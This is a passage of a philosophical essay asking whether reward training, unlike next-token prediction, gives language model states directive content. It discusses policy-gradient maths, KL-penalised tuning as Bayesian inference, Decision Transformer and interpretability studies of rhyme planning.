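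The conclusion changes if we count each token as an output, because the opening of the tenant's letter then becomes part of the input for the rest, and training can favour an opening that sets up a strong demand later. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, reports that Butlin takes this view in his later work on language agents. He counts preference-tuned chatbots as agents at the level of tokens, with the reservation that they are trained prompt by prompt and not over whole conversations. This seems right, and it implies that anything such a chatbot learned to do for later reward should extend no further than the end of its reply.

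Some people doubt that reinforcement learning has any special connection with agency. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* observes that researchers were already using the word "agents" in 1995, before the era of deep learning, so the name is no evidence about what present networks learn. The essay allows that success in video games and robotics is weak evidence of a connection. Butlin doesn't rely on the name, but his criterion concerns how a system learned, and a network can get reward by simpler means than pursuing a goal. If a chess network needs only a good reflex for each position, reinforcement learning may teach it only those reflexes.

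### Maps and travellers

The fact that reward selects states for their outcomes does not by itself show that those states are directive. A map helps a hiker reach a mountain hut by showing correctly where the path goes. If hikers kept only the maps that got them to huts, the surviving maps would have the function of getting hikers there, but they would still describe the mountains.

The Winner's fork state is like the map. Training preserved the state because it led to wins, but it did so only when there was a fork on the board, and the state did not create the fork. By Shea's conditions, the state therefore describes the position, just as it does in the Predictor. Reward might even make the Winner's description better, because ignoring a rare threat that masters overlook would make the Winner lose games but would barely worsen the Predictor's predictions.

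Reinforcement learning should strengthen a system's descriptions of the world if the system needs them to act well. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe action control in reinforcement learning systems as choosing whatever maximises expected reward in light of a predictive model of the world. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly defines an agent's desires in terms of its world model, so an agent can want only what it can conceive of.

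A defender could weaken the premise to say that reward training gives *some* states the function of producing outcomes. A description of the board doesn't select a move by itself, so some part of the Winner has to turn that description into a move. But the Predictor also has to turn its description of the board into an output. So far, the part of the Winner that selects moves need only make one move more probable, and both stages of training produce that thin kind of directing.

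For the difference to be real, the Winner would need something like a state that stays active for several turns and gets Black's king exposed, by a pawn sacrifice in one game and a rook lift in another. Training for wins could select such a state because exposing the opponent's king helps win games. Training on masters' moves could select a state that tracks the same plan in a master's play, but exposing the king would not be why training kept it. The weakened premise is therefore plausible, but it implies only that reward training can produce directive states, not that it must.

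A model may also not have separate parts for describing and directing. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note that standard reinforcement learning has one component for how things are and another for what is desirable, and they raise the possibility that the two are not distinct. The Winner might sort positions directly into ones to aim for and ones to avoid, without first describing them in neutral terms. Its states would then both describe and direct, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyus. In that case, the thesis would be right that reward adds direction, but wrong to suggest that it adds new states alongside the existing ones.

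Ratings are hard to classify for a similar reason. When the Atari system gives a joystick movement a high value, the rating could be an instruction to make the movement or an estimate of how many points will follow. Butlin's paper *Directive Content* (abstract on PhilPeople) raises the same problem for representations in general, which might instruct their consumer to perform an action or describe the action as having a certain value. The Atari system's ratings can be wrong about the points, and the system learns by correcting them, which suggests they are descriptive. But they also determine what the system does next, so on Shea's conditions they could well be both descriptive and directive.

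### Reward and desire

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) connects preference tuning with desire more explicitly than most work on language models. It treats a model as an agent that first selects a predictor, given the prompt, and it calls the agent's tendency to select one predictor over another its desire. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town. When asked whether it will rain tomorrow, the model could hold that same belief and either answer "yes" 30 per cent of the time or always answer "no" because that is the better bet.

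In this framework, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a model's desire by changing which predictors it favours in general. Instruction tuning also changes the desire for inputs in a suitable format, and a few examples in the prompt change it without any training. The paper therefore supports the claim that preference tuning affects something desire-like, but not the claim that reward introduces it.

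The title of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) is close to the thesis that prediction describes and reward directs. The paper applies "normative" and "descriptive" to whole models, which it compares in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. A model could behave more normatively in such settings because it has new directive states or because it describes a better-behaved character, so the paper's claim should be kept separate from the thesis.

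Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) offers a more direct argument from reward to desire. Schroeder distinguishes three things that go with wanting something: acting to get it, feeling pleasure when it comes, and treating it as a reward. He holds that only the last makes a state a desire, a view he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. To treat something as a reward, in this sense, is to be built so that representing it as having happened produces a learning signal. In humans, this signal involves a release of dopamine.

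Tan's 2019 undergraduate thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, sets out the case for this view. Creatures that could not move but delighted in sunshine and dreaded storms would seem to want good weather, although they would have no disposition to act. Desire does not require pleasure either. In a 1991 study of people addicted to heroin, participants pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but would not do so for saline.

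Tan concludes that some machines could plausibly have desires. Tan's example is an actor-critic system, in which one part selects actions and another evaluates the results and sends back a signal that changes the first part. If the Winner had a critic that sent such a signal in response to captured queens, the Winner would want to capture queens.

The source of the signal is a problem for the two-stage thesis. On Schroeder's theory, a desire produces learning, but the thesis requires learning to produce directive states. In preference tuning, the reward model and the training program generate the signal, and neither is part of the chatbot that people later use. The theory might therefore imply that the whole training apparatus desires polite answers but that the finished chatbot, whose weights no longer change, does not.

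In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes a related point about experiences that feel good or bad. In a simple network, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, and it changes the weights without affecting that processing. He adds that evaluation doesn't need continuing reward. AlphaGo's value network, for example, assesses possible future positions during play and so affects which move the system makes.

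Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes a version that better suits a model whose training has ended. Arpaly and Schroeder identify a desire with treating something as a reward on receiving it, whereas Pober identifies it with the reward system's expectation that the thing will be rewarding. An expectation can persist in the weights after training. But it can also be mistaken, as the detective's list can, so we would still have to look at how the model uses it before concluding that it directs anything.

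In a 2005 review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Leonard Katz objects that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". In ordinary life, a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, and it changes her later behaviour because she consciously expects more of the same. In reinforcement learning, a reward is whatever strengthens a disposition. A number that adjusts a language model's weights is clearly a reward in the second sense, but much of the appeal of the theory's link between reward and desire comes from the first.

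Butlin thinks that neither reward nor agency is enough for desire. The Sorbonne Université slides explain his position with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good about doing so. Something in him directs him to turn radios on, but it would be odd to say that he wants to. Butlin adds that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and that an agent must acquire its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. This helps the two-stage thesis because the thesis requires only directive content, so a chatbot with a state like Radioman's would satisfy it even if no chatbot wants anything.

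*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment on current models that report preferring some outcomes to others. The outcomes differ, for instance, in the number of lives saved. The quality of the models' work changed when a prompt urged them to try hard, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when good work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. Those reported preferences, at least, do not seem to have the function of bringing about the preferred outcomes.

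Other states may come closer to being directive. In his talk on valenced experience, Butlin discusses research on evaluative representations in language models, which affect the tasks a model chooses and whether it detects errors. He tentatively concludes that they come more from how a model represents the persona it is adopting than from reinforcement learning. If he is right, some of the best candidates for directive states in a chatbot depend on an ability that a model can gain from training on text, without any reward.

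## Whether prediction and reward are different objectives

The two-stage thesis relies on a contrast between matching a text that already exists and producing an outcome that earns a reward. This contrast is much less sharp in the mathematics of training, because researchers can rewrite prediction as a kind of reinforcement learning, and vice versa.

### The two updates

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives probability 0.5 to "Sydney", 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Melbourne". The document continues with "Canberra". Pretraining moves the weights in the direction that increases log *p*(Canberra) fastest, where *p* is the model's probability. This direction is written ∇ log *p*(Canberra).

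In reinforcement learning, the model samples an output *y* from its own probabilities and receives a reward *r*(*y*). The average update, called the policy gradient, is E[*r*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*)], where E means the average over the model's samples. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the prediction and reinforcement learning updates in the same notation. Both raise the log-probability of some text, and in reinforcement learning the reward determines how strongly.

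Suppose the reward is 1 if the model samples "Canberra" and 0 otherwise. The model samples "Canberra" 30 per cent of the time, and its other samples get zero reward and add nothing to the update, so the average update is 0.3 × ∇ log *p*(Canberra). This has the same direction as the pretraining update and 0.3 times its size.

We can check this with the scores, or logits, that the network computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. Prediction raises the correct token's score by 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's score by that token's own probability.

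| Token | Probability | Push from prediction | Average push from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.21 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |

Conversely, *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites ordinary next-token prediction as a policy gradient in which the correct token gets a reward of 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token, and every other token gets 0. The reward for "Canberra" would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which cancels the factor of 0.3. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" get no penalty and lose probability only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

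When the right answer is a single known token, rewarding the model for producing it strengthens the same states as training the model to predict it, but more slowly. If prediction training gives those states descriptive functions, the reward does too.

The factor of *p* matters more when training covers many questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares maximising the probability *p* of a correct answer, as standard reinforcement learning does, with maximising its logarithm, as prediction does. Standard reinforcement learning weights all questions equally, while the logarithm gives each an extra weight of 1/*p*. A question that the model answers correctly 1 per cent of the time therefore gets a weight of 100, and one that it answers correctly half the time gets a weight of 2.

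The same paper expands the logarithm as log *p* = −(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)²/2 − (1 − *p*)³/3 and so on, and shows that standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. That term is close to the logarithm when *p* is 0.9 (−0.1 compared with about −0.105) but far from it when *p* is 0.01 (−0.99 compared with about −4.6). The paper's method divides the total update by the number of correct answers instead of the number of attempts, and comes closer to the logarithm as the model makes more attempts.

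Common reinforcement learning algorithms differ in what they maximise. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the simplest policy-gradient method maximises *p*, the probability of a correct answer. Training on correct answers found by repeated sampling comes close to maximising log *p*, and GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, comes close to maximising arcsin √*p*. All three quantities increase with *p*. The choice between them affects how much a model learns from hard questions but has no obvious bearing on direction of fit.

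In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the log-probability of target texts at every stage of training. The targets come from documents in pretraining, from demonstrations in instruction tuning, and from the model's own successful answers in reinforcement learning. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles and found that mixing these sources gave higher accuracy than using them one after another, for the same amount of computing. When the sources are mixed, training has no point at which it switches from prediction to reward.

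The framework also allows the successful answers to come from another model, in which case the trained model is like Butlin's mimic. The loss has the same form whichever model wrote the answers, but on a selected-effects view the trained model's states could have different functions in the two cases.

### Matching and maximising

So far, the document has had only one possible continuation. Suppose instead that after "She poured herself a cup of", 60 per cent of documents continue with "tea" and 40 per cent with "coffee", and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. Let *q* be the model's probability for "tea". Its average prediction loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.6, so training on prediction favours a 60/40 split. In bits, the loss is about 0.97 when *q* is 0.6 and 1.42 when *q* is 0.9.

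Suppose the next word in the document is "tea" with probability 0.6 and one other word with probability 0.4, and the model samples "tea" with probability *q* and the other word otherwise. If the model gets a reward of 1 for matching the document and 0 for not matching, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is 0.52 when *q* is 0.6 and 0.6 when *q* is 1, so maximizing the reward puts all the probability on "tea".

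The two methods push the model in the same direction on every individual document, but they lead to different results because reward multiplies each push by *p*, the model's probability for the word that earns the reward. At 60/40, the pushes from prediction balance. Documents with "tea" push its score up by 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and those with "coffee" push it down by 0.4 × 0.6, the same amount. Under reward, the upward push becomes 0.144 and the downward one 0.096, so "tea" gains. The model then samples "tea" more often, and the process continues.

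A model that only maximises reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and code generation, where the output became less fluent and less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if several texts tie for the highest reward, the objective does not favour any particular division of probability among them.

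A change to the reward can make reinforcement learning match probabilities instead of maximising reward, so calling matching descriptive and maximising directive would not make all reinforcement learning directive. *SanSi* (2026), a paper about a model that chooses between options, subtracts the model's stated probability for the chosen option from the reward. Suppose "tea" earns 0.6 on average before the subtraction, "coffee" earns 0.4, and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9. After the subtraction, choosing "tea" earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, and choosing "coffee" earns 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. Training shifts probability towards "coffee" until the model reaches 60/40, where both choices earn 0 on average. The average update follows the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are.

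*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar result by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which makes the final probabilities of outcomes proportional to their rewards. *GFlowRL* (2026) trains language models to sample solutions more often the higher their reward, without concentrating on the best one. Developers can therefore use reward to train a model to match a set of proportions.

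Maximising reward does not make a state directive either. Suppose the detective earns a pound for every correct entry, and the shopper's coat hides one item. The detective knows that this man usually buys tea, so he writes "tea" and leaves out that it might have been coffee. The reward has changed how he reports his uncertainty, but his list is still a record of what is in the basket, and the entry is wrong if the man bought coffee.

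### A penalty for leaving the original model

In preference tuning, developers often prevent collapse with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π₀ is the original model and π the tuned one, the divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over outputs *y* sampled from π. It is zero only if the models give every output the same probability. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

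The best possible result has a simple formula:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers a complaint brusquely 60 per cent of the time and politely 40 per cent. The brusque reply has a reward of 0, the polite one has a reward of 1, and β is 1. We multiply 0.6 by exp(0), which is 1, and 0.4 by exp(1), which is about 2.72, to get 0.6 and about 1.09. Dividing both by their sum, *Z*, gives probabilities of about 0.36 for the brusque reply and 0.64 for the polite one.

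These probabilities give an average reward of 0.64 and a penalty of about 0.12, leaving 0.52. Keeping the original probabilities would give 0.40. Always replying politely would give the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.92, leaving 0.08. With a weaker penalty, such as β = 0.1, the best model would be polite more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. Training maximises β log *Z* minus β times the divergence between the tuned model and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, so the best model is π\* itself, where the divergence is zero. Maximising a penalised reward is therefore the same as matching a target distribution. This is awkward for the two-stage thesis, because the original model, the reward and β determine the target before tuning starts.

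Training may not get close to the target, though. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

### Whether Bayesian inference is description

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence and then normalises. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a rash is an allergy and a 0.4 chance that it is an infection. A test then gives a result that is 2.72 times as likely with an infection as with an allergy. The doctor's new probabilities should be 0.36 for an allergy and 0.64 for an infection, the same as the probabilities of the brusque and polite replies.

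Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that penalised reinforcement learning is better understood as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that this explains why the objective should include the penalty, which otherwise looks arbitrary. They note that maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that bring a model closer to a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised version. They think preference tuning succeeds because it matches the target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Ordinary supervised training also brings a model closer to a target distribution, in this case that of the texts in its data set.

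On this reading, reward training updates the model on an unusual kind of evidence. The doctor's test bears on a fact about the patient's rash, but a high score for a polite reply is not evidence that anyone wrote it. According to Korbak and colleagues, the evidence comes from assuming that the model is optimal with respect to the reward. The resulting probabilities are those of each reply, assuming that the reply is good. So although updating a belief on evidence is a way of getting it to match the world, it may not follow that reward training produces only descriptive states.

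A model could learn these probabilities as a description of good replies, but it could equally use them to choose a reply. Suppose a shopper writes his list by inferring what his basket would contain if his wife were pleased with it. He starts from what he usually buys and raises the probability of the things she likes. Although he made the list by inference, he still uses it to decide what to buy. Korbak and colleagues themselves connect their view to control as inference, a framework that treats decision-making in general as inference about an agent and its preferences.

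We can rewrite reward training as inference and prediction as a policy gradient, but neither form seems a good basis for conclusions about direction of fit. If the first rewriting made the products of reward training descriptive, the second would make the products of pretraining directive, and we could show that both stages produce both kinds of state just by choosing a notation.

A company could produce the target distribution without further training. Suppose it keeps the original model and adds a filter that accepts every polite reply and 37 per cent of the brusque ones, with the model trying again after each rejection. Customers will receive brusque replies with probability 0.36 and polite ones with probability 0.64, as they would from the ideal tuned model. No state inside the model has changed, so on a selected-effects view none has a new function. The formula specifies only the output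 probabilities, which different systems can produce in different ways.

### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Some training methods combine prediction and reward, so they are useful tests of the thesis. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes out reasoning about what might come next, and then guesses. It makes eight attempts at each position. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text exactly and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

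In one example, the text explains how to calculate the length of a vector and then reads "we can go over some". The model's reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words and compares them with how educational materials usually continue. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model related to DeepSeek R1 and trained it, without a KL penalty, on solutions to competition mathematics problems.

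On the hardest tokens, the trained model predicted correctly 23.75 per cent of the time. The starting model was correct 20.43 per cent of the time when it predicted directly, but only 1.41 per cent when it reasoned first. So training with this reward made the model's reasoning useful for prediction.

By the standard of the two-stage thesis, the final guess counts as descriptive because it succeeds by matching an existing document. If the thesis were that reward always produces directive states, this method would be a counterexample, because a state that represents how mathematics texts usually continue would earn rewards by being accurate.

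The reasoning differs from the guess because the document contains no reasoning for it to match. A state that makes the model consider another possibility, whether a word, a number or formatting, could persist because doing so led to better guesses. Its function could then be to get the guess right by varied means, which is what Ward requires of a directive representation. This is only a possibility, because Dong and colleagues studied the model's guesses and written reasoning but didn't look for such states.

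How a model is trained on a text can affect which abilities it keeps. In one experiment, training the starting model on mathematics texts by ordinary prediction lowered its score on a separate set of problems from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent. Reinforcement pretraining on the same texts instead raised it from 51.2 to 56.3 per cent. Ordinary prediction probably disrupted the model's reasoning habits by training it to continue the texts directly, without reasoning first.

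*RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction, and does so during pretraining, without a separate checker. If methods like these become common, "pretraining" will no longer reliably mean training without reward.

### Acting by predicting

A system trained only on prediction can also do well at a task that normally calls for reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-style network on recordings of other systems playing games and controlling simulated robots. At each step, the network learned to predict the next recorded action from the situation, the earlier actions and the total reward that the run went on to earn.

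To use the network, someone enters the total reward they want. The network predicts what a system that earned this much would do, and software carries out the predicted action. After each action, the software subtracts any reward received from the total still required.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a task of finding the shortest path to a goal. The reward is 0 for each step spent at the goal and −1 for each step spent anywhere else. They trained the network only on random walks. When they asked it for the highest possible total reward, it produced shortest paths, because the random walks with high totals were the ones that happened to go fairly directly to the goal. In the Atari game Breakout, the method scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The same network without information about future rewards scored 138.9.

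During training, the number for future reward describes how a recorded run turned out, and the network can't affect that result. When a user enters a desired total, the number's direction of fit changes and it works as an instruction, because the run hasn't happened yet and the user wants it to match the number.

It doesn't follow that the network's internal state changes in the same way. Training kept a state that registers the number because the number was correct about the recorded run and helped to predict its actions. By Shea's conditions, the state is descriptive, with content such as "this run earns 90 more points". When the network is used, the state is more like a forecast that the network's own actions help to make true. But on the deployment view, the state's function is to get the user the points they asked for, so it could well be directive.

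Decision Transformer is therefore a problem for anyone who infers directive states from successful action, or who thinks a system must learn from consequences to act well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names difficulty with trajectory stitching as the method's central limitation. Suppose one recorded journey goes from home to the station and another goes from the station to the airport. A method that passes credit back from later situations to earlier ones can join the two. A network that predicts actions from the results of whole recorded journeys may not, because no recorded journey goes from home to the airport.

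### Robots that copy demonstrators

Robot models raise the same question. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that SayCan's developers did not train its language model further on the robot's successes and failures, so attaching the model to a robot gave its states no new connection to the world. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA were trained further to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training plausibly gives internal states new functions tied to physical success. In their 2026 essay, they make a similar claim about Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series.

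RT-2 and OpenVLA learn largely by predicting what a demonstrator did. Suppose a person guides a robot arm to a cup and closes its gripper. The training program later gives the model the camera image and the instruction "pick up the cup", and updates the model to make the recorded movement more probable. The arm doesn't move during this update. If the model predicts a movement that would have knocked the cup over, the program corrects the model for departing from the recording.

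In this respect the model is like the Predictor, not the Winner. Physical success can still affect training indirectly, since developers may keep only the recordings in which the demonstrator picked up the cup. A state that registers the cup's position then helps the model predict successful movements, which supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's main point that the state is about a feature of the world. But the state describes where the cup is. Their claim that training selects states for helping to bring about results fits better if the robot makes its own attempts and training depends on what happens to the cup.

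When a robot model outputs "close the gripper", the output is directive because engineers built the arm to carry out the movements the model specifies. Similarly, the steps that SayCan's language model writes are goals for its controller. This does not imply that prediction gave any state inside the model a directive function. But if a robot were trained with a reward for lifting cups, an internal state that adjusted its grip to suit each cup would be a good candidate for directive content.

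### When outputs become inputs

Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, proved that a policy gradient can be written as supervised learning with rewards in place of labels. He still considered it a fundamental difference that a decision can influence the next situation only in reinforcement learning. Butlin's account of agency also relies on this difference.

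Rewriting prediction as a policy gradient doesn't remove this difference. Even if we imagine the model sampling "Sydney" and receiving no reward, teacher forcing still puts "Canberra" in its next input. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the same warning about its own version, which treats each token as an action.

When a model's outputs become its inputs, an early choice can affect later ones. Suppose a model can start a sorting program with either a loop or a recursive function, and it chooses each half the time. It finishes a working program 90 per cent of the time after starting with a loop, but only 20 per cent of the time after starting with a recursive function, because it then tends to make mistakes. Out of 100 programs, 45 with loops work and 10 with recursive functions do. About 82 per cent of the successes therefore start with a loop, so rewarding success makes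 the model more likely to start with one.

Suppose the model gets better at recursion and succeeds 90 per cent of the time with either opening. If it still chose each opening half the time, half its successes would start with a loop, and reward would no longer favour loops. The value of an opening depends on what the model is likely to write afterwards. A model that only predicts existing programs learns how often programmers started with a loop, and its own weakness at recursion does not change that proportion.

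The update has the same form in pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning, because both raise the log-probability of a program's opening. They differ in whether the consequences of the model's choice can affect which states training keeps. When they can, training can select a state because it steers the model towards something it will do or encounter later. Training may not select such a state, though, since a simple habit of starting with a loop would earn the same reward in this example. To select for something more flexible, training would have to include cases where the loop fails and the model must reach a working program another way.

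## Whether pretraining alone can produce directive states

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for directive states in a base model. To complete a couplet, the model has to end the second line on a suitable rhyme and lead up to it with the preceding words. A single internal state might determine the last word and adjust the earlier words to fit it. That state would reach one outcome by varied means, as Ward requires of a directive representation. If pretraining alone gave a state the function of doing this, the two-stage thesis would be false.

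### Rhymes that shape the line before them

In the best-known case, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the summary in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with a particular meaning.) When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different rhyme word and no comparison with a starving animal.

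Claude 3.5 Haiku has been through post-training, so this result can't show which stage of training produced the rabbit features. Maar and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using both the base and tuned versions of all but one, which had no public base version.

Researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token while the model read a new line that rhymed with "sick". If the model represents the coming rhyme at that token, its next line should now rhyme with "pain". In nearly all the models, the intervention produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without it. The clear exceptions were the base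 versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are weak at rhyming.

The intervention also changed the middle of the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the tuned version of Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the middle of a line prepared for its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the same model for a new last word. For example, they might show it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and see whether it wrote "trick". In every model, base or tuned, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one. Tuned models generally did better,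 but pretraining alone had already produced states that affect both a later word and the words before it.

What these states represent is less clear. Steering worked in all the models at the last word of the first line. A state there may only encode that the line ended in "brick". Steering it would then be like replacing that word in the text, and the model could rhyme with the new word without representing a target for its own line.

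A state at the line break is a better candidate, because the first line is over by then. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at a single layer produced the other couplet's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, though a probe could decode the rhyme from the same activations. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

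Ma and Rui compare models by family and size, not by stage of training. But Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These two base models are therefore the strongest candidates so far for directive states produced by pretraining alone. However, the state at the line break could still be a copy of the first line's final sound. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma3 27B to five attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position to another.

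### A stricter definition of planning

The 2025 abstract *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposed that a model plans within a single run of the network only if one of its representations causes the model to produce both a particular later word or concept and a context that suits that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the same standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and call these conditions forward and backward planning.

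The study mainly used tuned Qwen-3 models. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and a feature for "accountant" was active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely.

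The "accountant" feature did this mostly by activating other features, which in turn favoured "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze those features, the effect became much weaker. The "accountant" feature also seems to be active when a model reads about accountants. It may therefore contribute only the idea of an accountant, and the rest of the network may determine whether that idea describes something or directs what comes next, as in Shea's example of place cells.

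Hanna and Ameisen also gave their tasks to the base versions of these models. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions chose "an" correctly more often than the tuned ones. The tuned models were much better at a similar task that involved subtraction, such as choosing "is" in "there is 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen attribute these differences to the data in each stage, since post-training includes a lot of mathematics. They measured only the base models' answers, so they did not establish that base models use the same features. But the ability required for the "accountant" task does not come from reward.

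Their results for couplets were less favourable. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time and changed the words in the middle of the line. But the new words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old ones had, so by their definition the models planned forward but not backward.

This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when they asked for the last word, and strong steering towards a rhyme might hide any small advantage from a better-prepared line. They also identified rhyme features with a rule that misses many of them, whereas Maar and colleagues added the whole average difference between two rhymes. The evidence supports the claim that base models often prepare for a rhyme, but not that they do so reliably or far ahead.

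### Predicting a whole response from its prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model began its response. The probes could predict how long the response would be, which character would appear in a story, what answer the model would choose and how confident it would be.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated part of the work with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from the original study, and with the Qwen-3 models. They asked each model to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict the animal. But when they replaced all the activations at the end of one prompt with those from another, the model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time. In most cases the animal didn't change.

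The words before each animal also gave little indication of which one would follow. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious. A model's early states can contain information about a response simply because the prompt makes some responses likely. Someone reading the opening of a fairy tale may correctly expect a wolf without influencing whether one appears. States like these are poor candidates for directive content unless researchers can show that changing them changes the response.

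### How later errors change earlier states

It may seem odd that next-token prediction produces states that are useful several words later. The explanation is that training adds up the losses at every position in a document. Through attention, later parts of the computation draw on earlier states, so an earlier state affects the later losses too. If *h* is a state at position *i* and ℓₜ is the loss at position *t*, the total loss *L* changes with *h* as follows:

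∂*L*/∂*h* = ∂ℓᵢ/∂*h* + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂*h* + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂*h* + …

Suppose strengthening a rhyme state would add 0.01 bits to the loss on the first word of the next line but subtract 0.05 bits from the loss on its last word. The total loss would fall by 0.04 bits, so training would strengthen the state even though the next prediction would get slightly worse.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two ways that computation at one position could help a model predict later tokens. In pre-caching, training shapes the earlier computation to help with later tokens. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. If pre-caching matters, these models should predict text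 noticeably worse than ordinary models. At the scale of GPT-2, the difference was small, which favours breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined models trained on next-token prediction. It reports that when they learned to find paths, the computation before the first output already carried a good deal of information about much later steps, but when they learned text from a formal grammar, this information faded steadily with distance.

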